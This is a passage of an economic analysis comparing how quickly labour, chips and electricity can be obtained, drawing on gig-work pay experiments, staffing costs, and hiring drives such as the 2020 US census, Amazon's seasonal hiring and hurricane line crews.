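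Figures from ride and delivery companies give a better idea of the scale of physical work. Uber reported nearly 7 million active drivers and couriers a month worldwide in late 2023, and DoorDash reported that more than 8 million people delivered for it during 2024. Many people work for both, so the figures can't be added. Axios' *Nearly 5% of Mass. workforce is doing app-based work, study finds* (2024) cites an estimate of 7.3 million app-based workers in the United States. Axios' *America's hotspots for app-based work, mapped* (2024) puts the share at 4.3 percent of the national workforce and 9 percent in Washington, D.C. The consultancy Public First used 2022 platform data to produce the estimate for Flex, a trade group that represents DoorDash, Uber and Lyft and has an interest in showing that many people depend on them.

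An earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey found that only about 1 percent of workers used an app to work, according to KTVZ, a television station in Oregon. Definitions explain at least some of the difference, since a survey covering a single week misses people who drove only for a month the previous winter. To improve its count, BLS ran its survey of contingent work again in 2025 and tested new questions about app-based work for the 2026 round.

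### Registered workers and available hours

A person who has signed up to an app may be asleep, at another job or no longer interested. Most of those who do work put in short hours. According to KTVZ, DoorDash says 90 percent of its workers work fewer than 10 hours a week. At Uber in early 2023, 48 percent averaged fewer than 10 hours a week online and 71 percent fewer than 20.

DoorDash reports that its 8 million couriers earned over $18 billion in 2024, or about $2,250 each. If they made $20 for each hour of delivering, they worked about 900 million hours, or just over two hours a week per person. About 430,000 full-time workers could supply the same hours.

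Some of the unused time is available for more work. A courier who normally works on Friday evenings might also work on Tuesdays for better pay, and studies of how workers respond to higher pay give some idea of how large the raise would have to be. The rest is taken up by people's other jobs, studies and children. The same caution applies to sign-ups on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people.

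### How long each kind of worker takes to arrive

A ride or a restaurant delivery in a large city usually starts within minutes, because drivers are already on the road with the app open. This speed depends on the task being standard. A driver knows what to do with an address and a bag of food, but would need an explanation before checking whether a workshop has the right electrical supply. Household jobs such as moving or furniture assembly take hours or days to book, because the worker has to read the description, find a free slot and perhaps borrow a van.

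Staffing firms need days or weeks to supply workers, though a few warehouse workers may be able to start the next morning because the firms keep lists of people they have already interviewed. A first order takes longer because the firm will want to check the client's credit and agree on safety duties, and some workers will need a background check or a forklift certificate.

For ordinary employees, the hiring statistics allow a rough estimate. Employers had 7.739 million openings at the end of October and hired 5.365 million people during the month. If every hire fills an opening and every opening ends in a hire, the average opening lasts

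7.739 million / 5.365 million per month = 1.44 months,

or about six weeks. Neither condition holds exactly. Some people get jobs that nobody advertised, which means that advertised jobs take longer to fill than this. Employers also withdraw some openings, which pulls the other way. A buyer who pays above the going rate should wait less than average, and most openings are for lasting jobs that employers fill with more care than a week's shifts.

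Hiring workers in scarce trades can take months. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, put its members' backlog at around eight and a half months of work during 2025. A contractor with a backlog can still fit in a small repair, but a buyer with a large job may have to wait or pay enough to be served sooner. If no qualified person is available at a reasonable price, someone has to be trained, and an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

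### The same measures applied to chips and power

New equipment for computing and electricity is slow to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. S&P Global reported in 2025 that US buyers of gas turbines faced waits of up to seven years. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's cluster of data centres, said in 2024 that a new data centre needing more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years for a connection.

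Waiting times for chips vary more. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated the wait for Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, at eight to eleven months in late 2023 and three to four months by early 2024. Those waits were for chips from existing plants. New plants take years to build and bring into production. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024.

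Most of these waits probably did not become short in 2026. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September, and ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) attributes part of the growth to a boom in AI investment. Investors in that boom are buying the same chips, transformers and turbines.

Existing computing and power are available much sooner. Renting a cloud machine takes minutes, and a site with a suitable connection can draw electricity immediately, up to the connection's limit.

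The table applies the four measures of liquidity to all of these. The lead times are derived from the figures above. The other columns are rougher because nobody publishes data on, for example, how much an order for 500 movers would raise the price.

| Resource | Lead time | Price impact of a large order | Quantity available soon | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Existing capacity* | | | | |
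| Driver or courier | Minutes | Quick, through surge prices and bonuses | Thousands of hours a week in a large city | Good for standard trips |
| Household task | Hours to days | Small for one job | Depends on free slots nearby | Varies with the worker |
| Agency warehouse worker | Days to weeks | Moderate if one site needs hundreds | Hundreds in a large logistics area | Some absences, which the agency can fill |
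| Licensed electrician | Weeks to months | High | Few with free time in any one place | Good, with an official inspection for many jobs |
| Rented cloud computing | Minutes for a small order | Small at first, then rationing | A few machines for a new customer, thousands by contract | Very high |
| Power at a connected site | Immediate | Small | Up to the connection's limit | Very high |
| *Added capacity* | | | | |
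| Newly trained electrician | Four to five years | Higher apprentice pay may attract recruits | None | Unknown until trained |
| New AI chips | Months, up to about a year in a shortage | High in a shortage | What large customers have not reserved | High once installed |
| New chip plant | Three years or more | High for specialised tools and builders | None | Delays are common |
| Large transformer | About two and a half years | High | Occasional spare or used units | High once installed |
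| Gas turbine | Up to seven years | High | Occasional cancelled orders or used units | High once installed |
| Large grid connection | Up to seven years | Money often can't shorten the queue | Sites that already have one | High once connected |

Labour is not generally faster to obtain than chips or power when compared like for like. Computing can be rented as quickly as the most readily available existing workers can be hired, and training a new electrician takes longer than getting a new transformer.

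Labour has an advantage in the middle of the range. People can learn simple jobs such as packing boxes in a day, so money can add capacity for that kind of work within weeks. A buyer with no chips of its own can't add to the world's supply that quickly at any price, although it can outbid other customers for chips already running.

### What $1 million buys in a week

Suppose a buyer wants $1 million of physical work done in the United States within seven days. The prices below are assumptions for late 2026, based on published wages where these exist.

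Couriers come first because they are the quickest to hire. New York City set minimum pay for app-based delivery workers at $21.44 an hour from April 2025. If the platform adds 40 percent for its own costs and profit, an hour costs the buyer about $30. The buyer pays no payroll tax because couriers are usually self-employed. The money buys about 33,000 hours, or about 67,000 deliveries at two an hour. If each courier works 10 hours that week, the buyer needs about 3,300 couriers. That is less than 0.1 percent of the country's app-based workers, but it would be a noticeable share in any single city, and bonuses would probably have to rise to attract them.

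Buyers of warehouse shifts hire through an agency and pay a mark-up on the wage. The American Staffing Association's *Understanding Staffing Profit* (2023) itemises the charge for a worker earning $17.00 an hour. Social Security and Medicare tax adds $1.30, federal and state unemployment taxes add $0.78, and workers' compensation insurance adds $0.34. The agency's overhead is $5.49 and its profit is $0.85. These items bring the hourly cost to $25.76, 52 percent above the wage. *Understanding Staffing Profit* also gives overhead as 18.7 percent, which fits a total bill of about $29, so benefits or other costs may add a few dollars. Paychex's *What Is a Staffing Agency* gives a typical mark-up of 25 to 75 percent.

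Full-time agency workers had median earnings of $818 a week in July 2023, or about $20 an hour, so $22 is a reasonable wage for 2026. With a 50 percent mark-up, the buyer pays $33 an hour and gets about 30,000 hours. That is roughly 3,800 eight-hour shifts, or 760 people working five days each. The mark-ups at the low and high ends of Paychex's range would give about 4,500 and 3,200 shifts.

The staffing industry's $29.9 billion in sales for the last quarter of 2025, divided among two million workers over 13 weeks, comes to $1,150 per worker per week. At that price $1 million buys about 870 worker-weeks, close to the earlier figure of 760, especially as some temps work part time.

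How hard it would be to find the 760 people depends on where they have to work. They would make up about 0.4 percent of the people who start agency work in the United States each week. In Texas, where staffing firms employed 1,369,200 people in 2024, about 26,000 start in an average week, so the 760 would be 3 percent of them. In a single Texan city, they could be a tenth or more of the people starting, many of whom do office work. The 760 people would also need a warehouse to work in, and about 40 supervisors if each can manage a crew of 20.

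Licensed electricians cost more and are harder to find. BLS put their median wage at about $30 an hour in May 2024, so $32 is a fair guess for 2026. A 75 percent agency mark-up, which covers payroll costs, raises that to $56, so $1 million buys almost 18,000 hours. An electrical contractor that supplies supervision, vans and insurance might charge $100 an hour. At that rate, $1 million buys 10,000 hours, or 250 electricians working 40 hours each.

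Few places have 250 electricians available at once. If a metropolitan area has 5,000 and 3 percent of them are between jobs, the buyer can hire those 150 but has to draw the other 100 away from existing customers. It could fly people in, but electricians' licences often aren't valid in other states, and airfares and hotels would use up part of the budget. The buyer probably couldn't spend the whole $1 million on electricians in a week without paying far more than the usual rate.

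The same money buys a lot of existing computing or power. At an assumed $3 an hour per high-end AI chip, it can rent about 2,000 chips around the clock for the week, although a new customer would probably have to negotiate for that many. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it buys 10 million kilowatt-hours, enough to supply a steady 60 megawatts or so for the week if the site has a large enough connection. If it doesn't, the buyer can still spend the money on couriers by the weekend, but hiring them won't provide the missing power.

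## Studies of how workers respond to higher pay

A buyer who suddenly wants 3,300 couriers in one city has to offer them more than they earn now. How much more depends on the labour supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in labour offered when pay changes by one percent.

The elasticity depends on whether one buyer raises pay or all of them do. If every buyer in the city raises courier pay together, the extra hours have to come from people who would otherwise be resting, studying or doing other work. A buyer who raises pay alone can also draw couriers away from other buyers, so it should get a larger response. Suppose the elasticity for the whole city is 0.5. Doubling the city's courier hours would take four times the pay. But a buyer who uses 1 percent of those hours and wants twice as many needs the city's couriers to work only 1 percent more in total. That takes a pay rise of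 about 2 percent, even if all the other buyers match it to keep the hours they have.

This calculation assumes that couriers know about every offer and care only about the pay. Real workers miss offers, prefer some jobs to others and stay with apps they know. The elasticity facing one buyer can therefore be far lower than the calculation implies, and economists have to measure it.

### The price of a larger order

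A common way to write the supply of labour is

L = A × w^e

where L is the labour offered, w is the wage, e is the elasticity, and A is a constant that sets the scale. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, derive a curve of this shape by assuming that a certain number of workers see each job, and that each worker weighs the pay against a private liking or dislike for the task. In their version, A grows with the number of people who see the offer.

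To get k times as much labour, the buyer needs a new wage w′ that satisfies A × w′^e = k × A × w^e. Dividing both sides by A × w^e leaves (w′/w)^e = k, so

w′/w = k^(1/e)

The total bill is the wage multiplied by the labour, so it grows by a factor of k × k^(1/e), or k^(1+1/e).

| Elasticity | Wage rise for 10% more labour | Wage rise for twice the labour | Total bill for twice the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
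| 0.5 | 21% | 300% | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 8% | 78% | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 5% | 41% | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 2.3 times |

Suppose a buyer can hire 100 movers at $25 an hour but wants 200, and the elasticity of labour supply is 2. The wage rises to about $35 and the hourly bill from $2,500 to about $7,070. Each extra mover adds an average of about $46 an hour to the bill, more than the $35 wage, because the first 100 get a raise too. If the buyer could keep the first 100 at $25 and pay each newcomer just enough to come, the bill would be about $5,550. A platform can do something like this by sending workers different bonuses. It would be harder with a crew on a single site, whose members can compare their pay.

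### Extra hours from people already driving

Uber drivers are convenient to study because the company can change pay for only some of them and records the time they spend online. Several of the researchers worked for Uber, which supplied the data.

*Uber versus Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2021) reports an experiment in Boston in 2016, when the city had almost 20,000 active Uber drivers. Uber normally kept 20 or 25 percent of the fares. The researchers let randomly chosen drivers keep the full fare for a week, which raised their pay by 25 or 33 percent. The elasticity of hours worked was about 1.2, so a 25 percent raise produced roughly 31 percent more hours and a 33 percent raise roughly 41 percent more.

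Those figures describe only the drivers who accepted the offer. *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2018) uses the same experiment and two later ones in Houston, and reports that about 60 percent of drivers accepted in each. The offer was free, and accepting it took one click on a form. If the other 40 percent drove as usual, hours across everyone who received the Boston message rose by roughly 19 to 25 percent. More people would probably ignore messages from a buyer they had never heard of.

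Drivers were even more wary when they had to pay up front for the raise. In a second stage, Angrist and colleagues offered a "lease", in which a driver paid a fixed sum in advance and then drove without the usual fee. If the usual fee is 25 percent of fares, a driver gains from a $100 lease by collecting more than $400. Many drivers who would have gained still refused. A buyer who asks workers to buy a uniform or put down a deposit first will probably lose some of them, even if the job pays well overall.

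The Boston figure of 1.2 includes both extra work and work that drivers moved from Lyft, Uber's main competitor. Caldwell and Oehlsen separated the two in two ways. Lyft was absent from Houston between November 2016 and May 2017, so drivers there had no Lyft hours to move to Uber. In that experiment, women worked about 7 percent more hours for a 10 percent raise, and men about 3 percent more. In Boston, Lyft rejected some older cars that Uber accepted, so some drivers could use only Uber. Across the experiments, drivers who could use only Uber worked 8 percent more for a 10 percent raise, while those who could also use Lyft worked 12.8 percent more on Uber.

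These estimates are imprecise and partly compare different cities, but records of a large bonus programme in a single city show a similar gap. In response to a 10 percent raise there, men who could not use Lyft worked about 10 percent more, and men who could use it worked almost 14 percent more. For women, the increases were 8 percent and nearly 12 percent.

*Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026), the newest version of this work, reports a larger effect. Access to one competing platform nearly doubles the elasticity of labour supply that Uber faces. The paper expresses this as a markdown, the share of the value of a worker's output that a profit-seeking employer could keep because workers are reluctant to leave. Under the standard formula, the markdown is 1/(1+e), where e is the elasticity. It falls from 68 percent without the rival to about 50 percent with it, which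 corresponds to elasticities of roughly 0.5 and 1. A low elasticity lets a large employer underpay its workers, but it also makes hiring more of them expensive.

A company that raises pay gains few hours from a competitor with a small workforce. The 2018 paper estimates that a 1 percent raise at Uber cut eligible drivers' hours on other platforms by 2 to 4 percent. It uses an earlier estimate that Uber drivers earned 93 percent of their ride-hailing income from Uber. If hours divide in the same way, even a 4 percent cut in the remaining 7 percent moves less than 0.3 percent of a driver's total hours. A new buyer with no workforce is in Lyft's position, so it has many more hours to draw on.

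Researchers usually have data from only one of the buyers that workers switch between. Cohen, Moon and Sinchaisri (2025) try to address this by combining a major ride-hailing company's trip records with public data on its drivers' other options. Without such data, an estimate from one platform can't reliably show how much of the extra labour is new and how much was drawn away from other buyers.

### Hours at a time the buyer chooses

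In all these experiments the drivers decided when to work, so the results may not apply to jobs where workers must arrive at the same time, such as a crew lifting a machine together.

Chen, Chevalier and colleagues used Uber data to estimate how the lowest pay a driver will accept changes from hour to hour (*The Value of Flexible Work*, 2017). Someone might drive for $15 an hour on a free evening but want $60 an hour to miss a child's school play. Chen and colleagues calculated that the same drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible schedules at prevailing pay. The drivers' surplus, which is the difference between what they earned and the least they would have accepted, was more than twice what it would have been on inflexible schedules.

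The calculation comes from a model, since nobody forced these drivers onto fixed shifts. The drivers had also chosen a job with free hours, and agency workers probably mind a schedule less. For a buyer recruiting through gig apps, however, the lost hours could be expensive to replace. If only a third of the hours remain, the buyer has to triple them to get back to the original number. That takes a raise of 73 percent if the elasticity is 2, and about 150 percent if it is 1.2. These figures assume that workers on fixed shifts respond to pay as strongly as workers with free hours do, which may be too optimistic.

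### What happens after two months

A raise that lasts longer than a week also attracts new people. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) covers 36 American cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its basic fares in each city, usually at slightly different times, so the researchers could compare cities where fares had just changed with cities where they had not.

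When fares rose, drivers' hourly earnings increased immediately. But drivers worked more hours and passengers took fewer trips, so drivers spent more time waiting, and after about eight weeks hourly earnings had returned to roughly their original level. On average, a 10 percent fare increase lowered the share of working time that drivers spent carrying passengers by about 7 percent and surge pricing, the extra charge at busy times, by about 2 percent. Together, the three changes left hourly earnings almost unchanged (1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 1.00).

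Passengers got about 6 percent shorter waiting times for their money. Similarly, a buyer who pays above the usual rate for deliveries over several months may find that most of the premium goes towards having couriers wait nearby. That is worth paying for if the buyer needs a courier within minutes, but mostly wasted if the delivery can wait several days.

In a 2017 draft, *Labor Market Equilibration*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle concluded that the supply of drivers is "highly elastic" because anyone can join and nobody limits their hours. In the 2023 paper, Hall and colleagues state explicitly that they do not estimate supply elasticities, only how the market moves from one equilibrium to another. The later wording is safer, because drivers may be accepting more hours at the same hourly earnings only because each hour has become less tiring or costly. Waiting for a fare is easier than driving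 and uses less fuel, and some drivers run errands with the app on.

Marginal Revolution's *Minimum Wages for Gig Workers Can’t Work* (2026) goes further and treats driver-hours as close to perfectly elastic at the market wage. With perfect elasticity, 1/e in the formula would be zero and a large order would not affect the wage. Fisher's *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (2025) estimates from public data that Uber's market power lowers drivers' earnings by 15 percent. Uber could not have this effect if drivers left whenever it paid slightly less than the alternatives. Fisher's figure depends on a model, but it makes perfect elasticity hard to accept for any single platform. The blog's approximation is more plausible for all driving work in a city over several years.

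Unpaid time spent looking for tasks also lowers what a wage offer is worth. Cantarella and Strozzi, in *Task search and labor supply in the platform economy*, use a survey of platform workers across Europe to measure how they respond when search time changes their effective pay. A one-hour job at $25 that takes half an hour to find pays about $17 for each hour spent. A buyer who offers the same person six hours in a row at the same hourly rate raises that figure to about $23.

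### Household tasks on Taskrabbit

Taskrabbit jobs are closer to moving a laser cutter. In *Outsourcing Tasks Online*, the economists Zoë Cullen and Chiara Farronato studied Taskrabbit's records from when the marketplace was still growing, and compared cities and periods with different numbers of buyers and sellers. When demand doubled, workers did almost twice as many tasks. Prices hardly rose, and the chance that a requested task found a worker fell only slightly.

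If tasks rose by 90 percent and prices by 5 percent, for example, the formula would give an elasticity of about 13, far above any of the Uber estimates. The likely explanation is that many people had signed up, had free time and were waiting for jobs at the going rate, so they took the extra work without needing higher pay. But their free time is limited, and an order far larger than the changes in the data could exhaust it.

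Cullen and Farronato also found that doubling both buyers and sellers doubled the number of matches, so a larger marketplace doesn't by itself make it easier for each customer to find someone. Matching worked better where people lived close together and where customers asked for similar tasks. A remote buyer can choose a dense city and divide an unusual job into ordinary ones, such as "collect a boxed item" and "assemble a bench from instructions".

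### One small buyer on Mechanical Turk

The lowest estimates of how strongly workers respond to higher pay come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where "requesters" pay people for small computer tasks such as labelling pictures. The estimates are low even though workers can switch requesters in seconds and so might be expected to move for slightly better pay.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, found that workers took better-paid tasks almost no faster. They collected records of about 645,000 batches of tasks and measured how long each batch stayed up before workers had taken all of it. They used machine learning to adjust for each task's description, time limit and other features, because better-paid tasks may also be longer or duller. The elasticity was about 0.08, meaning that doubling the reward made a batch run out only about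 5 percent sooner.

They also reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random, some of which may have been run by members of the same team. In one, 1,800 people who had asked to hear about future work were divided into three groups of 600. Each group was offered a different amount to sort a product review as positive or negative, and could see only its own offer. The number who accepted was 357 at three cents, 351 at four cents and 371 at five cents. Acceptance was therefore 4 percent higher at five cents than at three, although the pay was two-thirds higher. The average elasticity across all five experiments was 0.14.

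Dube and colleagues think workers responded weakly to higher pay because they had different tastes and poor information. Tasks varied in length, in how enjoyable they were and in how reliably the requester paid, and workers couldn't sort the list by real hourly earnings. A requester who added a cent was therefore changing only one of several things workers cared about, and pay was not the easiest of these to judge.

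An elasticity estimate of 0.1 can give absurd results when the formula is applied to a large change. Doubling the labour would multiply the wage by 2^10, or 1,024, so a five-cent task would have to pay $51.20. That is implausible, because even at $5 for sorting one review, workers would drop other tasks and tell their friends.

In another of the experiments, people had to think of uses for a brick, and 68 of the 131 people offered no pay still accepted, although under the formula labour falls to zero when the wage does. The formula also fails at the upper end because it places no limit on labour. In the review experiment, 62 percent of the 600 people offered five cents accepted, so no wage could have doubled the number of acceptances from that group. Showing the five-cent offer to another 600 people would have doubled acceptances without raising the pay per task. In the formula, this means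 raising A instead of w.

An elasticity is therefore reliable only for pay changes about as large as those the researchers tested. The Uber experiments tested raises of 25 to 39 percent. At an elasticity of 1.2, the formula gives a 78 percent raise for doubling labour. This is twice the largest raise tested, so it is a guess about how drivers would behave.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates run from 0.1 to almost unlimited, mostly because the studies measured responses to different changes. On Mechanical Turk, one requester paid more for the same task, while on Taskrabbit, customers as a whole requested more tasks. A buyer who needs one particular job done within the hour is in the same position as the Mechanical Turk requester, and a higher price may help very little if few people are looking. A buyer with 500 ordinary jobs across many cities is closer to the Taskrabbit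 case and may get them all done at roughly the usual price.

Workers can be flexible about their hours without being quick to change buyers. The Houston drivers had no other app to leave, and they still worked more when their pay rose. Switching takes knowledge and effort even when it looks easy. Caldwell and Oehlsen found that the gap in response between drivers with and without access to Lyft was widest among the young, who probably handle two apps more easily. A new buyer benefits from flexible hours only after workers have found it and decided to trust it. Hiring through an app they already use avoids much of that delay.

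How long a pay change lasts affects the response in two opposite ways. A one-week raise encourages people to work now and rest later, so some of the extra hours may come out of the following week. A raise that lasts for months loses that effect but gives new people time to sign up. The Boston elasticity of 1.2 measures the response to a short raise and is a poor guide to the response to a long one. Similarly, the 50 percent markdown in Caldwell and Oehlsen's latest estimate comes from short experiments. A platform that cut pay to that level would probably lose more drivers over a year than over a week.

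Estimates from ordinary jobs also vary with the method. Sokolova and Sorensen (2021), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies of the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer. Some studies measure directly how labour responds to the wage, while others measure how the wage responds to the amount of labour and take the reciprocal. The direct method gives clearly smaller elasticities, even after Sokolova and Sorensen control for 22 other differences between studies.

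They suggest that labour market institutions may prevent employers from using much of their power over wages. For example, if a union contract fixes pay, an employer's wage barely changes when it hires more people, so inferring labour supply from that change makes supply look very elastic. The smaller, direct estimates are a better guide for a new employer that has to raise its offer to attract workers.

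### Unfamiliar buyers and unusual jobs

In all the gig studies, people did routine, lawful work through platforms they already knew. The Boston and Houston experiments included only drivers who had completed at least four trips in the previous month. None of the studies compared workers' responses to known and unknown buyers, or to ordinary and strange requests.

An unknown buyer may have to offer more than a familiar one to attract the same workers. If a worker thinks there is a one-in-five chance of not getting paid, a $30 job is worth $24 on average, and the buyer would have to offer $37.50 to bring that back up to $30. A platform that holds the money until the job is done can remove most of this extra cost. The buyer's reputation can do the same after enough completed jobs, but a buyer in a hurry hasn't had time to build one.

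Some people will refuse suspicious work at any wage, which reduces A, and those who remain may want to be paid for the risk of arrest as well as for their time. An elasticity measured on Uber drivers can't be used to estimate how many people would remain. The buyer could make up for a smaller pool by showing the offer to more people, as the requester on Mechanical Turk could, but anyone who sees a suspicious offer might report it.

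## Records of large hiring drives and skilled-trade shortages

The Uber experiments changed the pay of people who had already signed up as drivers. An employer running a large hiring drive also has to find, screen and train people and get them to turn up, and can lose many of them along the way.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau mails a form to most households once a decade and then sends "enumerators" to the addresses that don't answer. Enumerators need a smartphone and short training, but they don't need to know a skilled trade.

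In January 2020 the Census Bureau (2020) wanted up to 500,000 temporary census takers and planned to train them in March and April. The pandemic stopped field work, and hiring for the door-to-door visits began on 14 July instead. *2020 Census* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 309,391 census takers hired by 18 August, an average of almost 9,000 a day for five weeks.

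The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *2020 Census Alert* (2020) reports that just under 220,000 people were trained and ready on 17 August, when the Census Bureau needed just over 300,000, so about 73 percent of the places were filled. GAO reports that about 35 percent of the people who started training did not show up for field work, compared with the 10 percent the bureau had expected. On two August days for which the inspector general gives figures, 30 and 33 percent of the people expected at training did not attend.

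If those rates had held throughout, getting 1,000 people into the field would have taken about

1,000 / (0.70 × 0.65) ≈ 2,200

people signed up for training. Some had received their offers as early as December 2019 and had lost interest, and others skipped their fingerprinting appointments. The bureau's director said that more than 900,000 people had accepted job offers and, according to TribLive, that it needed so many "to cover attrition".

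*How did the 2020 census affect employment?* (Harris, Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2022) shows that census employment peaked at 288,000 in August, about half of what the Census Bureau had expected. The operation still finished, partly because enumerators completed 1.92 cases an hour, compared with a planned 1.55 and with 1.05 in 2010. GAO's *Decennial Census* (2021) reports that the bureau completed 99.93 percent of about 64 million cases by 15 October and spent $1.43 billion, $180 million less than budgeted. That comes to $22 a case, or roughly $43 for each hour of enumerators' time. However, the completed cases include those where a neighbour answered the questions or where the bureau used tax records after a single visit.

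The Census Bureau's pay varied by county. Federal News Network found rates of $29.50 an hour in Montgomery County, Maryland, $22.50 in the county next door and $18.50 in Dorchester County on the state's Eastern Shore. Unemployment was very low before the pandemic, and the bureau raised pay in 73 percent of counties in December 2019, according to KUNR's *Lawmakers, Advocates Worry Bureau Won't Fill Half-Million 2020 Census Jobs*. Pay rose from $17 to $21 an hour in most counties in western North Dakota, where oil companies compete for workers, according to the State of North Dakota. During the field work the bureau also paid $98.4 million in awards, mostly for working longer hours and finishing more cases. Just under half of the local managers who answered GAO's survey were satisfied with what the awards achieved.

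Staff shortages were much worse in some places than nationally. In mid-August, 37 of the 248 local offices had less than half the enumerators they needed. The bureau sent about 26,000 enumerators to work outside their own areas, including more than 1,200 to Shreveport, Louisiana, after a hurricane. Shreveport still ended with 22,588 unfinished cases. Extra workers could not solve every problem. Of 40 field supervisors GAO interviewed, 24 said their enumerators had trouble getting into buildings.

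Hiring so fast also weakened the checks on workers. Nearly 8,000 enumerators failed the test at the end of training but kept receiving cases without the supervised visit that should have followed, because the software that recorded test scores had no link to the software that assigned cases. Government Executive's *Census Hired Hundreds of Thousands to Conduct Its 2020 Count* (2022) describes a later inspector general's report that found the bureau had let people with serious problems in their background checks deal with the public. To catch errors and invented answers, the bureau repeated about 1.57 million interviews.

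The five weeks of rapid hiring came after years of preparation. The Census Bureau had begun recruiting almost two years before the planned census date, and it had 248 offices, an online application system and a training course. Its *2020 Census Operational Assessment Report* counts 3,086,000 applications, or about eleven for every enumerator at the peak. A new buyer hiring at the same pace would have no such list of applicants.

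### Seasonal work at Amazon

Amazon repeats a hiring drive of similar size every year. It plans to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holiday season, 20 percent more than in 2025, and to pay seasonal workers an average of $20 an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026). The total includes permanent jobs. Amazon is hiring in a weak seasonal market. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas expected the fewest retail holiday jobs since 2008.

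Amazon wrote in its 2025 announcement that seasonal roles often fill within minutes of being posted. According to Retail Dive, applicants in 2024 could receive a conditional offer as soon as they applied, and nearly a third of holiday workers come back. Returning workers already know the building and how to use the scanner.

Recruiting cost more when workers were scarce. For the 2021 season, Amazon sought 150,000 workers at $18 an hour or more. FreightWaves' *Amazon to hire 150,000 seasonal workers* reports $3,000 sign-on bonuses and up to $3 an hour extra in many places. For someone who works 40 hours a week for ten weeks, the bonus adds $7.50 an hour. With the full extra $3, pay comes to $28.50 an hour, 58 percent above the $18 base wage.

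Keeping workers is harder than finding them. Amazon hired more than 350,000 people between July and October 2020, but many lasted "just days or weeks", according to Verdict's summary of a New York Times investigation. It was losing about 3 percent of its hourly staff each week. Axios' *Amazon's relentless worker churn* (2021) puts annual turnover at around 150 percent, so keeping 1,000 jobs filled for a year means hiring about 1,500 replacements.

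Leaked Amazon documents suggest that new recruits leave fastest. According to one quoted in Engadget's *Amazon’s attrition costs $8 billion annually according to leaked documents*, only one in three people hired in 2021 stayed for 90 days or more. Amazon would not confirm the figures, and some short stays may be seasonal jobs that ended on schedule. The $8 billion estimate covers staff at every level, including managers.

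High turnover can eventually exhaust a local labour market. According to another internal paper, Amazon might "deplete the available labor supply" in some American metropolitan regions within a few years. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, reported that turnover among warehouse workers averaged 124 percent a year in New Jersey counties with Amazon warehouses, compared with 72 percent in counties without them (NELP, 2022). The comparison doesn't prove that Amazon caused the gap, because counties with its warehouses may also have more employers for workers to move between.

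Amazon can tolerate this turnover because it already has buildings, supervisors and software that shows new workers which shelf to go to. A buyer that first had to rent a warehouse and write the instructions would lose far more each time somebody left.

### Line crews after a hurricane

Repairing power lines takes years of training, yet utilities can bring in thousands of qualified people within days. When Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, about 950,000 customers were without power at the peak. By the third day of the recovery, the number had fallen to 160,000, according to Walton in *160K customers without power in Southeastern US* (2026). An opinion piece by Scofield, *When the storm comes, our lineworkers drive toward it* (2026), describes thousands of line workers from Alabama and as many as 25 other states driving towards the storm.

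The visiting crews came in small groups from many employers. Boone Electric, a Missouri cooperative, sent ten people on the Saturday, and the state's electric cooperatives sent 184 in all, as Shiner reports in *Boone Electric sends 10 lineworkers to Alabama* (2026). Two utilities in central Florida sent another 30, according to WFTV's *KUA and OUC sent 30 workers* (2026).

Much of the speed comes from mutual-aid agreements that utilities sign long before a storm. These settle who pays, who insures the crews and who directs them. The utility that asks for help repays the costs of the utility that sends crews, so they don't have to negotiate a price during the outage. As a storm approaches, regional groups of utilities hold calls to match requests with offers, and some crews set off before it hits.

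The crews can also start work soon after they arrive. American utilities use broadly similar poles, transformers and safety rules, and a local employee can show visitors where the network differs. A crew usually comes with its own foreman, bucket trucks and tools, and its members have worked together before. The host utility supplies the poles and wire, and arranges food and beds. The Gilmer Mirror's *‘It’s What We Do’* (2026) reports that the utility SWEPCO sent first-time storm responders to Florida alongside veterans. The newcomers already had jobs at a utility.

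Pay probably affects the speed less than any of this. Line workers earned a median of about $92,600 a year in 2024, and storm work adds long days at overtime rates, but they remain employees of the utility or contractor that sent them. None of the reports on Isaias gives a drop-out rate, but it should be far lower than the census rate, because a worker who refuses to go may risk losing a permanent job.

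The visiting crews explain only part of the recovery. Utilities also credited improvements to the grid, and Florida Power & Light said its underground lines had performed eight times better than its overhead ones. Repairs tend to go fastest at the start, when fixing one main line can reconnect thousands of homes.

After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico's bankrupt public utility did not ask for mutual aid from the mainland for about six weeks. It instead gave a contract worth up to $300 million to Whitefish Energy, a Montana company that had two full-time employees when the storm hit. By paying very high rates, Whitefish recruited a few hundred skilled workers through subcontractors within weeks, whereas an established mutual-aid network can send thousands within days. Whitefish billed $319 an hour for a line worker, and the utility cancelled the contract after a public outcry. The last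 customers waited about eleven months for power, though the repair would have been slow in any case because Maria had wrecked most of the grid and everything had to come by sea or air.

### Electricians and pipefitters for data centres

Data-centre builders have plenty of money but need skilled people for years. Electricians install the switchgear, cabling and backup power, and pipefitters build the cooling systems. A large site can employ thousands of people at once. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had more than 6,000 workers a day in 2025.

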